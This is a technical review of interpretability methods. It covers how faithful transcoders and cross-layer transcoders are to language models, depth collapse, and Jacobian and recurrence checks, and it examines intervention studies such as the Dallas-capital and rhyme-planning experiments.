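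Ordinary training text also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and website notices. A datapoint feature for a licence would be accurate if the original network had memorized the licence too, but an attribution graph can't show whether it had. Olah presents the work as preliminary, and it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does in language models.

### A replacement that skips a step

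A transcoder has to imitate every layer, which should limit how far its steps can diverge from the original network's. Olah points out that two sorting algorithms would probably be the same algorithm if their memory had to match after every step.

This argument is weaker for a CLT, because its features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, shows what can go wrong. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer computes four intermediate values:

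$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The second layer then computes $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network perfectly. The PLTs' second-layer features read the intermediate values, as the original network does. With enough pressure toward sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features, only eight first-layer features that together formed a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected matching pairs and canceled the corresponding intermediate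 values.

The difference becomes visible when somebody interferes with an intermediate value. Take $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$:

| | Original network | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $e = 1$ and $g = 1$, so $i = 1$ | One feature writes $e = 1$, $g = 1$ and $i = 1$ |
| $e$ set to 0 after the first layer | $i = \text{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$ | $i$ is still 1 |

A researcher who trusted the CLT would conclude that $e$ has no influence on the answer, although the original network can't produce this answer without $e$. None of the usual scores would reveal the mistake. The reconstruction is perfect, so an attribution graph would show no reconstruction error, and the replacement and completeness scores would both be 1.

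The same thing could happen with the Dallas prompt if a CLT had a feature that responded to "Dallas" and promoted "Austin" directly. Interventions confirmed the Texas step in the published graph, but not the direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". That path may exist in the original network, or the CLT may have introduced it, and we can't tell which from the graph alone.

### Why extra decoders are almost free

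The CLT's loss favors shortcuts because it penalizes active features but hardly penalizes the number of layers they write to. The sparsity penalty for one feature is $\lambda \tanh(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert\, a)$, where $\lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert$ is the length of the feature's joined decoder vectors. This length grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. For example, four decoders of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, not 4. The tanh then levels off, so even this increase adds very little to the penalty.

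Suppose a feature with one decoder has $c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert\, a = 2$, so its penalty is $0.964\lambda$. Adding three more decoders of the same length doubles the number inside the tanh to 4 and raises the penalty to $0.999\lambda$, an increase of about $0.035\lambda$. Three separate features in later layers would add $2.89\lambda$, about 80 times as much. The open training library *CLT-Forge* joins the decoders in the same way, so its standard loss also favors adding decoders to one feature over using separate features.

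Replacing the penalty with a fixed number of active features doesn't remove the incentive. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank all of a CLT's features on each token and keep only the highest-ranked ones. Their ranking multiplies a feature's activation by the joint length of its decoders, so a feature that writes to more layers is more likely to be kept.

A CLT's extra decoders have a legitimate purpose. Several layers of a network sometimes act like one large MLP, each adding to the same feature without using what the others have just written. This is called cross-layer superposition, and a single CLT feature represents it correctly. A single feature is wrong when a later layer reads an intermediate result and turns it into something else, as the second layer of the XOR network does. Depth collapse is the study's term for a CLT moving such multi-step computation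 into early features. One sign of a genuine second step is that the intermediate result points in a different direction from the final one. But a CLT feature that legitimately persists from layer 1 to layer 10 can look just like one that has skipped layers 2 to 9.

Depth collapse is easy in the XOR network because a table of its inputs needs only 16 entries. A CLT with millions of features could likewise have a separate shortcut for every well-known American city, but it couldn't have one for each of the 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers. Depth collapse is therefore more plausible for recalling facts than for calculations with many possible inputs.

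### Signs of depth collapse in language models

Nobody has a complete list of the true steps in a real language model, so the ICML study looked for the traces that depth collapse should leave. The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, aiming for about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers in every layer, even though they were trained jointly in the same way, so it is unlikely that GPT-2's first layer simply needs more features.

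Zhuo and colleagues provide a partial check on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They let their CLT divide 360 active features per token among 36 layers, an average of 10 each. Layer 3 received 13.8, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain the early surplus in the same way as the ICML study. However, the middle layers received the most, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16. Across layers 5 to 27, a layer's share had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard the layer was to reconstruct when every layer had the same number of features. The results suggest a bias toward early features, but a much milder one than in GPT-2 small. The study has no PLTs for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the bias comes from cross-layer decoders.

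The ICML study also built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts to Gemma 2 2B and added up how much each layer's features contributed to the top answer. The contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers with PLTs, but nearly all came from the first two layers with a CLT. Some of this shift would occur even with a faithful CLT, because a feature that the network repeats across ten layers appears in the CLT only once, at the first of them. The CLT and PLTs also came from different developers, so they may differ in other ways that matter.

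The most concrete example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this word. One promotes any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another verb in the same form. By this account, the model combines ordinary grammar with some memorized information about the particular word. The CLT graph suggests pure memorization, because its important late features connect mostly to features in the first two layers, many of which identify single tokens.

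The researchers gathered evidence for the verb-list features independently of the licence. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists, and on none of 20 prompts without them. When they pushed the features in the opposite direction, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph.

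This makes it likely that Gemma uses some general grammar here and that the CLT missed it, but it doesn't show that depth collapse was the reason. CLTs seem to do badly on memorized text in general, which the researchers haven't been able to explain, and this may be another example. They also acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this prompt and the PLTs wrong. A critic of the study objected that the case shows only that one CLT missed one feature. The researchers replied that the loss rewards such omissions and that they were preparing more cases.

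### Comparing features with the original's neurons

Another approach is to test a transcoder on a network whose basic components are easier to identify. *Sparse Transformer* trained a five-layer language model on children's stories in which only 8 of a layer's 8,192 neurons can be active on any token. Each MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, and most neurons respond to one recognizable concept. A transcoder of the same width and sparsity could in principle copy the layer exactly. In one middle layer, the transcoder's normalized error was only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest transcoder vector was 0.709 (two vectors with that similarity are about 45 degrees apart). Rare neurons may partly explain the low similarity, since they affect the average as much as common ones but barely affect the error.

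The transcoder still did much better than a sparse autoencoder, which scored 0.465. *Sparse Transformer* attributes this to the transcoder having to predict the layer's output from its input, and argues that this requirement rules out unfaithful solutions. Olah's datapoint feature shows that the requirement does not rule out every unfaithful solution, since a transcoder trained under it learned that feature.

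Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar gap without requiring sparsity. They trained ordinary MLPs to imitate one MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B. The largest had the same form and number of neurons as the original. It left 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but only 72.6% of the original's neurons had a close match in it. An imitation one eighth as wide left 15.2% of the variance unexplained and closely matched only 0.9% of the original's neurons, although it had enough neurons to match 12.5%.

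For real transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski compare Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of slopes, in which each entry gives the change in one output for a tiny change in one input. On Olah's repeated list $p$, the first three rows and columns of the original's Jacobian $J$ and the datapoint feature's Jacobian $\hat{J}$ are

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{J} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

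In the original, each output depends only on its own input. The datapoint feature makes every output depend on all three inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski measure the match by the cosine similarity of the two tables:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{ij} J_{ij}\hat{J}_{ij}}{\lVert J \rVert\,\lVert \hat{J} \rVert}.$$

An alignment of 1 means the slopes agree apart from their overall scale, and 0 means they are unrelated. The two tables above have an alignment of $3 / (\sqrt{3} \times 3) = 0.58$, even though both produce the same output on $p$.

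On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a public transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the original MLP. The neuron-aligned features, whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron, reached 0.3 by themselves. All the other features together reached about 0.05, although the typical figure across several transcoders is nearer 0.1, according to the paper's appendix.

Some of the shortfall in the 0.3 score is unavoidable, because a few dozen active features can't reproduce every slope of a layer with thousands of neurons. A fairer comparison is with an equal number of the layer's own most active neurons. In late layers, those neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and came fairly close to the best possible score for so few components.

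The other features' low score is harder to dismiss. The measure somewhat favors neuron-aligned features because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of its neurons' contributions. But a feature that represented a real combination of neurons should also match some of the slopes, and these features matched very few.

### Which features recur in a second run

If a feature reflects something in the original network, a second transcoder trained from different random starting weights should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. A TopK transcoder keeps a fixed number of features active per token. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run had a feature with a similar encoder and decoder.

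| Features in each transcoder | Recurring features | Share of these that are neuron-aligned | Share of all activity from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 30% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 14% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features. Most features did not recur, partly because a TopK transcoder's features that are not neuron-aligned depend to some extent on their random starting weights. For these features, the median cosine similarity between the final encoder and its starting point was 0.48, compared with almost zero for neuron-aligned features.

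The result is quite different for JumpReLU transcoders, which most of the attribution graphs discussed so far use. At a width of about 262,000, roughly 67,000 features recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron-aligned. At least 54,000 features therefore recurred for some other reason, which Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate. This weakens their broader suggestion that neuron-aligned features may be the only consistent structure transcoders learn.

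Shabalin and Piotrowski also present their interventions as more clear-cut than they are. They studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier work had traced the calculation to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of 63 transcoder features closely aligned with those neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing a second group of 24 loosely aligned features had no noticeable effect on its own, and they regard these features as artifacts of training. But removing both groups together lowered accuracy to 30.6%. The second group therefore seems to matter once the first is gone, perhaps because the two partly duplicate each other.

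In two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence against cross-layer connections. But features that faithfully captured cross-layer superposition would show the same pattern, because each would represent neurons in several layers and need not resemble any one of them.

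The paper states several limits. Its main results cover per-layer transcoders on models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and mostly English text. Jacobians describe only the response to tiny changes. Apart from case studies such as the one on addition, the paper doesn't test how well transcoders predict the effects of interventions.

### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for slopes that differ from the original's:

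$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert^2.$$

Computing both tables in full would take an enormous amount of computation. Olah instead picks a random direction $v$ and compares how the two outputs change when the input moves slightly along it. The squared difference between these changes, $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v \rVert^2$, is proportional to the full penalty when averaged over many directions. In the absolute-value example, this penalty removed the datapoint feature but left the features for the first three numbers slightly rotated.

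Olah describes two weaknesses of matching Jacobians. First, training can find features with large weights that are barely active, which change the slopes a great deal but add little to the sparsity penalty. The tanh penalty reduces the incentive for this. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other purposes, the Jacobian contains a strong response for that feature and nine weak responses caused by sharing the neurons. A transcoder that reproduced all ten responses would be copying side effects of superposition.

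To address depth collapse, the ICML study proposes penalizing each decoder separately, so that four decoders of length 1 count as a length of 4 instead of 2. The researchers had not tested this, but another researcher tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 models and found that it made little difference to how unevenly the active features were spread over the layers. This may be because the tanh function flattens out at large inputs. In the earlier example, the change would raise the number inside the tanh from 4 to 8 for a feature with four decoders, but the penalty would rise only from $0.9993\lambda$ to almost exactly $\lambda$. To discourage long-range writing, the penalty would have to keep rising with the number of decoders.

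Letting each feature write only to the next few layers would be a firmer limit. In an 80-layer model, a five-layer window would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. Shortcuts could still form inside the window, which would be large enough to hold the whole two-layer XOR network. A CLT with this limit would also need several features to represent a single feature that really persists through many layers.

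The study mentions two further, untested options. A penalty on uneven numbers of active features across layers might force the CLT to create features for layers that do little. A reward for features that track real neurons would tie the CLT more closely to the original network, but it would also favor the neurons that transcoders were meant to improve on.

### Does a different mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

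One critic of the ICML study argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The critic suggested running the XOR network and its CLT on numbers other than +1 and −1 to see whether their outputs diverged. Lange, one of the study's researchers, thought the test worthwhile but said that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, yet an explanation of how one works would be false of the other. The critic did not dispute the definition, but saw no reason to care about a difference that never produces a wrong prediction.

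The XOR example shows where the two sides part. This one-step formula gives the network's final answer without any intermediate values:

$$i = \sum_{\pm,\,\pm} \text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a - b) \pm (c - d) - 3\big),$$

where the sum covers all four combinations of signs. It agrees with the two-step network on every input between −1 and 1, not just the 16 original ones. The two finally diverge on larger inputs: at $a = 2$, $b = -1$, $c = d = 1$, the two-step network gives 1 and the formula gives 0. The critic's test could therefore find no difference over a wide range of new inputs. Setting $e$ to zero would reveal one immediately, because the formula has no $e$.

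Much of the disagreement depends on whether "predictions" include predictions about interventions. If they do, a replacement that skips a step makes wrong predictions, and can even get the direction of an effect wrong, as in the surrogate paradox. If they don't, the critic's standard is too weak for most uses of a replacement model. Somebody who only wants to know how a network will answer a prompt can run the network. People study its steps to edit one, monitor one, or find out whether the network worked out an answer or recalled it, and all of these depend on the steps being ones the network actually takes. The critic is still right that a difference with no effect on any input or intervention would have no practical importance.

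### Checks to run on a replacement

A researcher who wants to know whether the Texas step in a graph belongs to the original network can begin by training a second transcoder from different random weights. The features for Dallas, Texas and Austin should all have counterparts in the second run. For PLTs, only the layers on the claimed path need retraining. A missing counterpart is a warning but isn't conclusive, since the second transcoder may have split the same concept among several narrower features. The two runs should also have unrelated starting points. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that starting the encoders at neuron directions raised the share of features resembling a neuron from 11% to 92%, so two such runs would agree partly because of their shared starting point.

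Recurrence across runs can't rule out errors that the training encourages, because both runs use the same loss and text and may learn the same datapoint feature or skip the same step. Comparing a CLT with PLTs is a better test for skipped steps, since PLT features can't write past their own layer. The researcher should trace the same prompts with both and compare the graphs and the number of active features in each layer. The clearest warning is a layer whose MLP affects the answer but which has no active CLT features. If only the PLT graph contains a Texas step, the claim that the original network skips Texas is unsafe. If both graphs contain it, depth collapse can't explain the result, although both kinds of transcoder could still have memorized the same repeated text.

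Comparing Jacobians tests each layer more directly. The researcher moves the layer's input slightly in the direction that represents Texas and checks whether the outputs of the original MLP and the transcoder change in the same way. This test would have revealed that the CLT in the XOR example computes its answer by different steps. On inputs where the answer is true, a small increase in $e$ raises the output of the original's second layer by the same amount, but the CLT has no second-layer features to respond. A score for the whole layer needs a baseline, such as the score of an equal number of the layer's most active neurons. A good match shows only that the two respond alike to small changes. Suppressing the Texas features altogether is a large change, so the researcher still has to test its effect on the original network.

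## Testing the conclusion on the original network

Researchers can use an attribution graph to predict what will happen if they change a feature, then check the prediction by making that change in the original network. This is the closest equivalent to measuring the true endpoint in a clinical trial. The check is evidence only if it could have failed, and some common ways of running it make failure less likely than it seems.

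### Choices to make before the test

The earlier sample claim about state capitals specifies the features, layers, strength, predicted effect and controls in advance. The researcher must also choose the token at which to make the change. They then run the original network with the change, without it and with each control, and record the probability of each answer of interest.

If theory doesn't settle one of these choices, the researcher can tune it on a few practice prompts and then keep it fixed on new ones. Intervention strength usually has to be tuned this way. Ameisen and colleagues describe the strengths they used as somewhat ad hoc. To change an answer, they often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original activation, because setting it to zero was not enough. When they added a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often used activations far above its usual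 range. They suspect they needed such large changes because each feature captures only part of its mechanism.

Setting a feature to minus five times its normal value tests the effect of opposing the feature, rather than just removing it, and the network may never be in that state on ordinary text. It helps to report results at a range of strengths. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" on the same question in English, French and Chinese, the answer switched at about four times the features' normal activation in all three languages. A threshold that recurs across languages is better evidence than one success at a strength found by trial and error.

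### How constrained patching can build in the answer

With per-layer transcoders, a researcher can change a feature's activation from $a$ to $a'$ by adding $(a' - a)\,d$ to the MLP's output, where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector. The original MLP keeps running, so its output still includes everything the transcoder fails to reconstruct.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, which complicates matters. In the original network, a change in layer 2 may itself cause the change in layer 3. If a researcher adds the feature's decoder vector at both layers while the network runs, layer 3 gets the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They record the MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$ from an undisturbed run, then fix the outputs of every layer up to a chosen layer $m$ at

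$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (a' - a)\,d^{\ell}, \qquad \ell \le m.$$

The MLPs after layer $m$ compute normally. Attention patterns stay at their undisturbed values throughout.

Fixing the outputs solves the double counting but also guarantees some of the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that feature A in layer 1 supplies 3 of the 5 units of input to feature B in layer 4. The researcher sets A to zero and applies the change through layer 3. B's input must then fall to about 2. The original network's second and third MLPs might have made up for the loss of A, but here their outputs are fixed. The fall in B therefore only repeats the arithmetic behind the edge from A to B.

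Changes in C and the output word do test the conclusion, because the original MLPs from layer 4 onward determine them. Extending the change through layer 8 would invalidate that test too, since it would overwrite the MLP responses through which B affects C. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence.

Holding parts of a network fixed can also help show whether a feature acts directly on the output or through other features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* asked whether Qwen-3 models already represent "accountant" when they choose "an" over "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is". Multiplying the accountant features by five made "an" much more likely in models that had been getting it wrong. But this might have happened only because those features' decoder vectors point toward "an". When the researchers repeated the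 test with all other features frozen, leaving only such direct effects, the effect was much weaker, so most of it must have passed through other features, as the graph had suggested.

### The Dallas intervention

Lindsey and colleagues found the California features that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" by tracing the prompt again with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This second graph had the same shape as the first, with California features where the Texas features had been.

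Swaps with places that are not US states needed a stronger push, and these places may fit less naturally into a mechanism for naming state capitals. The other branch of the graph also behaved as predicted. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model finish the sentence with something else.

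Constrained patching may itself have forced some of the changes in features, depending on the layers involved, but nothing in the method makes a model name the right city, "Sacramento". If the Texas features had played no part in the original answer, suppressing them and activating their California counterparts would probably have left the answer as "Austin" or produced something irrelevant.

The California features might instead push the model toward "Sacramento" whatever the question is. A researcher could test this by making the same swap in a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the features represent California, the model should now answer "Los Angeles".

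A correct prediction is stronger evidence when the prediction is precise. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes 36 + 59 with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which looks as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91, so a theory based on the first result would have failed this test.

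### Checks on many features at once

Case studies test the mechanisms that researchers found interesting, but Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader checks. For 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and recorded how much each later feature changed in the original network. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings and equals 1 if they agree completely, was 0.72.

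The rank correlation of 0.72 is fairly strong, with three qualifications. First, the researchers used constrained patching over three layers, so some of the agreement is built in. Second, a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. Third, the influence scores have no sign, so the comparison used the absolute size of each change. If one feature lowered another when the graph showed it raising it, the result would still have counted as a success. The correlation therefore can't reveal the surrogate paradox, which is an error of this kind.

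A second check compared the whole internal state of the two models. The researchers made the same change at one token in the local replacement model and in the original, and subtracted the undisturbed run from each. This left a predicted change $\hat{p}$ and an actual change $p$ at every later layer. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.8, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4:

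$$\frac{\lVert \hat{p} - p \rVert^2}{\lVert p \rVert^2} \approx 0.4.$$

Predicting no change would give an error of 1. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the lowest possible error is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so at this point the predicted changes are roughly the right size and most of the error is in their direction.

The two models diverge over further layers. The predicted direction of the change gets gradually less accurate, and the predicted size can become very wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the errors in size. PLTs did about as well as CLTs on direction.

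Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem to clash with the successful case studies, but the case studies test much coarser claims. In them, researchers usually change a whole group of features and check only whether other groups, or the answer, move the expected way. The Dallas result therefore doesn't justify using the graph to predict how far the probability of "Austin" will fall when a researcher halves a particular feature.

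### Planning a rhyme

In the best-known test of this kind, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen "rabbit" only when it reached the last word, or it could have chosen the word before starting the line and written toward it.

The graph placed an important part of the process on the newline token between the two lines. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise that line.

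To test whether the model planned the final word at the newline, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem. They made this change at one token at a time, and it affected the final word only at the newline. The planned word also seemed to shape the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" produced a transition that suited "habit" instead.

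Finally, they activated the features for either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The scoring may have been slightly generous, since one of the four successes they print for "rabbit" ends in "hare". Even so, neither word is a likely ending for most poems, so a rate near 70% is hard to explain unless the features influence how the line ends. The test doesn't show how often Claude plans without intervention, because an injected plan can steer a line that the model would otherwise have improvised.

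### A stress test on small models

The original experiment used a private model and a private transcoder, so outsiders could not repeat it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar intervention on four open models with six open CLTs, in seven combinations. The study separates three claims: that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the newline, and that features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. Evidence for the first claim alone would not rule out improvisation.

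The differences from the original are large enough to affect the result:

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Jacopin |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters |
| Finding features | Traced back from the word the model wrote | Searched for decoder vectors that promote rhyming words |
| Main prompts | The model writes the whole second line | The prompt stops just before the rhyming word |
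| Strength | Not documented | Eight values, all reported |

How the features are found probably matters most. Searching decoder vectors finds features that make the model say a word immediately. The search could miss a feature that represents a word for later use, because its decoder vector might look different.

Jacopin recovered only the first of the three claims. In six of the seven combinations, the intervention worked only at the last token of the prompt, and in the seventh it worked only at the token before that. In a wider analysis of 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected feature, 247 pairs had a detectable effect, which always peaked at the last token. The newline had no effect on the rhyme in any of them, and a count of every active feature showed no concentration of rhyme-related features there.

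### What each control revealed

Jacopin's controls are worth following one by one, because several of them changed the interpretation.

The simplest is to report absolute probabilities beside ratios. These are four of the seven combinations, each at its best strength and position:

| Model | Injected word's probability before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.00000005 | 0.48 | about 10 million |
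| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000001 | 0.85 | about 800,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, first CLT | 0.0000003 | 0.009 | about 34,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, second CLT | 0.00000003 | 0.0000045 | 157 |

Even after a 157-fold increase, the model would still almost never write the word. Only the Gemma and Llama combinations at the top of the table reached a probability high enough to noticeably change what the model writes.

The position of the peak means little, because random features usually peak in the same place. Jacopin replaced the injected feature with ten random features from the same layer and measured how much each one raised the probability of the word it most promotes. All ten peaked at the last token on Gemma, and nine of ten did on Llama. The last token is next to the output, so almost any injected feature affects the next word most there. But the chosen features had much larger effects, raising their words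 to probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85, while no random feature raised its word above 0.003. For Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen feature's 0.009 was only about four times the best random result, so Jacopin does not count it as a specific effect.

Pushing in random directions of equal norm tests whether any push of that length would have had the same effect. Ten such directions never raised the target word's probability above 0.00007 in any of the three combinations tested. Before the experiment, Jacopin had set the limit for random controls at a tenfold increase, but many random pushes exceeded it for common words such as "that", making them 10 to 200 times as likely. Jacopin switched to an absolute limit after seeing the data, although the reason for the switch is sound.

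Random controls may also be more informative when a researcher activates features than when they remove them, because a random change is more likely to spoil an answer than to produce the right one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, removing random features occasionally made Qwen-3 worse at choosing between "a" and "an", but boosting random features never made it better.

The results depended heavily on the choice of feature and strength. With one transcoder, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme raised the ratio from 3.5 to about 34,000. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25. A study that reports only one hand-picked feature at one strength doesn't show this variation.

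A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended the prompt at the newline and let the models write the whole last line. These runs produced 8,640 lines. On Gemma, activating "around" at the newline while suppressing the natural rhyme made 703 of 720 lines begin with "around", while none did without the intervention. The intervention was strong, but its effect did not last until the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still has the poem's original rhyme.

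None of the six ways of counting the results of this experiment supports a real change of rhyme. By the criterion Jacopin had registered in advance, lines with the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but a line could meet that criterion by repeating "around" at the end. Among lines that did not contain "around" before the final word, the count fell from 20 to 4. This recount was not planned in advance.

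### Testing without the transcoder

All of those results depend on transcoder features, so a critic could argue that Jacopin used the wrong ones. Activation patching avoids this problem because it doesn't require features, labels or a choice of intervention strength. The researcher runs the original network on two prompts and copies its internal state at one token of the first run into the same place in the second.

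Jacopin used pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. He copied the residual stream at the newline, in every layer, from one poem to the other. The fourth line then took the donor poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying. Chance could explain the difference, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The newline state differed between the poems, so it contained some information about the last word, but the model made little or no use of it for the rhyme.

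Three further controls tested the method. Patching a poem with its own state changed nothing, and patching at a mid-line token before the poems diverge, where the two states are identical, also changed nothing. An earlier version of the code failed this mid-line check, which exposed a bug. Patching from a poem whose third line ended in a rhyming word did not significantly change how often the model kept its rhyme, so the procedure does not disturb rhymes in general. The experiment used only Gemma 2 2B because Llama rhymed too rarely on these prompts.

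In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) patched much larger models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline at the best layer changed the rhyme to the donor's in 63% of samples, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. Up to about layer 30, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme instead. The information seems to move from that word to the newline, and five attention heads account for most of the transfer. Every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, kept relying on the last word, and patching the newline had almost no effect.

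Ma and Rui also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the coming rhyme from the network's internal state. In the largest model of each family, the probes could predict the rhyme from the state at the newline, but only Gemma-3-27B used this information. Researchers therefore need an intervention to test whether the network uses a representation they have found with a probe or a transcoder.

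### What the rhyme results establish together

The studies tested different claims, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a positive result on Qwen-3. It used per-layer transcoders, although Jacopin describes them as cross-layer. At the end of a couplet's first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the line's rhyme and activated features for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, because the 14-billion-parameter model completed a correct rhyme only about 60% of the time without intervention.

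But this shows only that the models carry the sound forward. It doesn't show that they choose a word early and build a line around it. The researchers tested this stronger claim by removing the last word from each line and having the steered model supply it. The model found the new rhyme about equally often whether the preceding words came from the steered line or the original one, so the steered line's earlier words had not set up the new rhyme. In most of the graphs, the model seems to take the rhyme from the first line as it nears the end of the second. That agrees with Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 relies on the rhyming word itself.

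The evidence that a model chooses a particular word at the newline comes mainly from Claude. Jacopin's results do not refute it, as Jacopin acknowledges. The small models may be unable to plan, or may plan in a way these tests miss. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because a 27-billion-parameter model used the newline and a 70-billion-parameter model did not. Gemma-3-27B does not fully replicate the Claude result either, because the patch shows that the newline carries a rhyme but not that it carries a chosen word.

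### Why reconstruction is no substitute for intervention

Šekrst and Geld give a general reason for insisting on interventions. Their main example is the natural language autoencoder, a tool that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 to describe a model's internal state in ordinary English. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an internal state into a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, estimates the state from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, and the reconstructions account for about 60 to 80% of the variance in the internal states of three Claude models.

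A description can identify a state without being right about what the state does. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to reconstruct the state from the first half alone, so the score might hardly change if the second half said instead that the model was guessing the reader's social class. Suppressing the state could distinguish the two descriptions, because the model should become blunter if the state softens bad news.

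Šekrst and Geld support this with one of the developers' tests. Removing true claims about the text from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. But false claims on a related topic also helped more than unrelated false claims, which suggests the score depends on how close a claim is to the topic rather than whether it is true. All of these claims were about the text the model was reading, and nobody had tested claims about what the model was doing with it.

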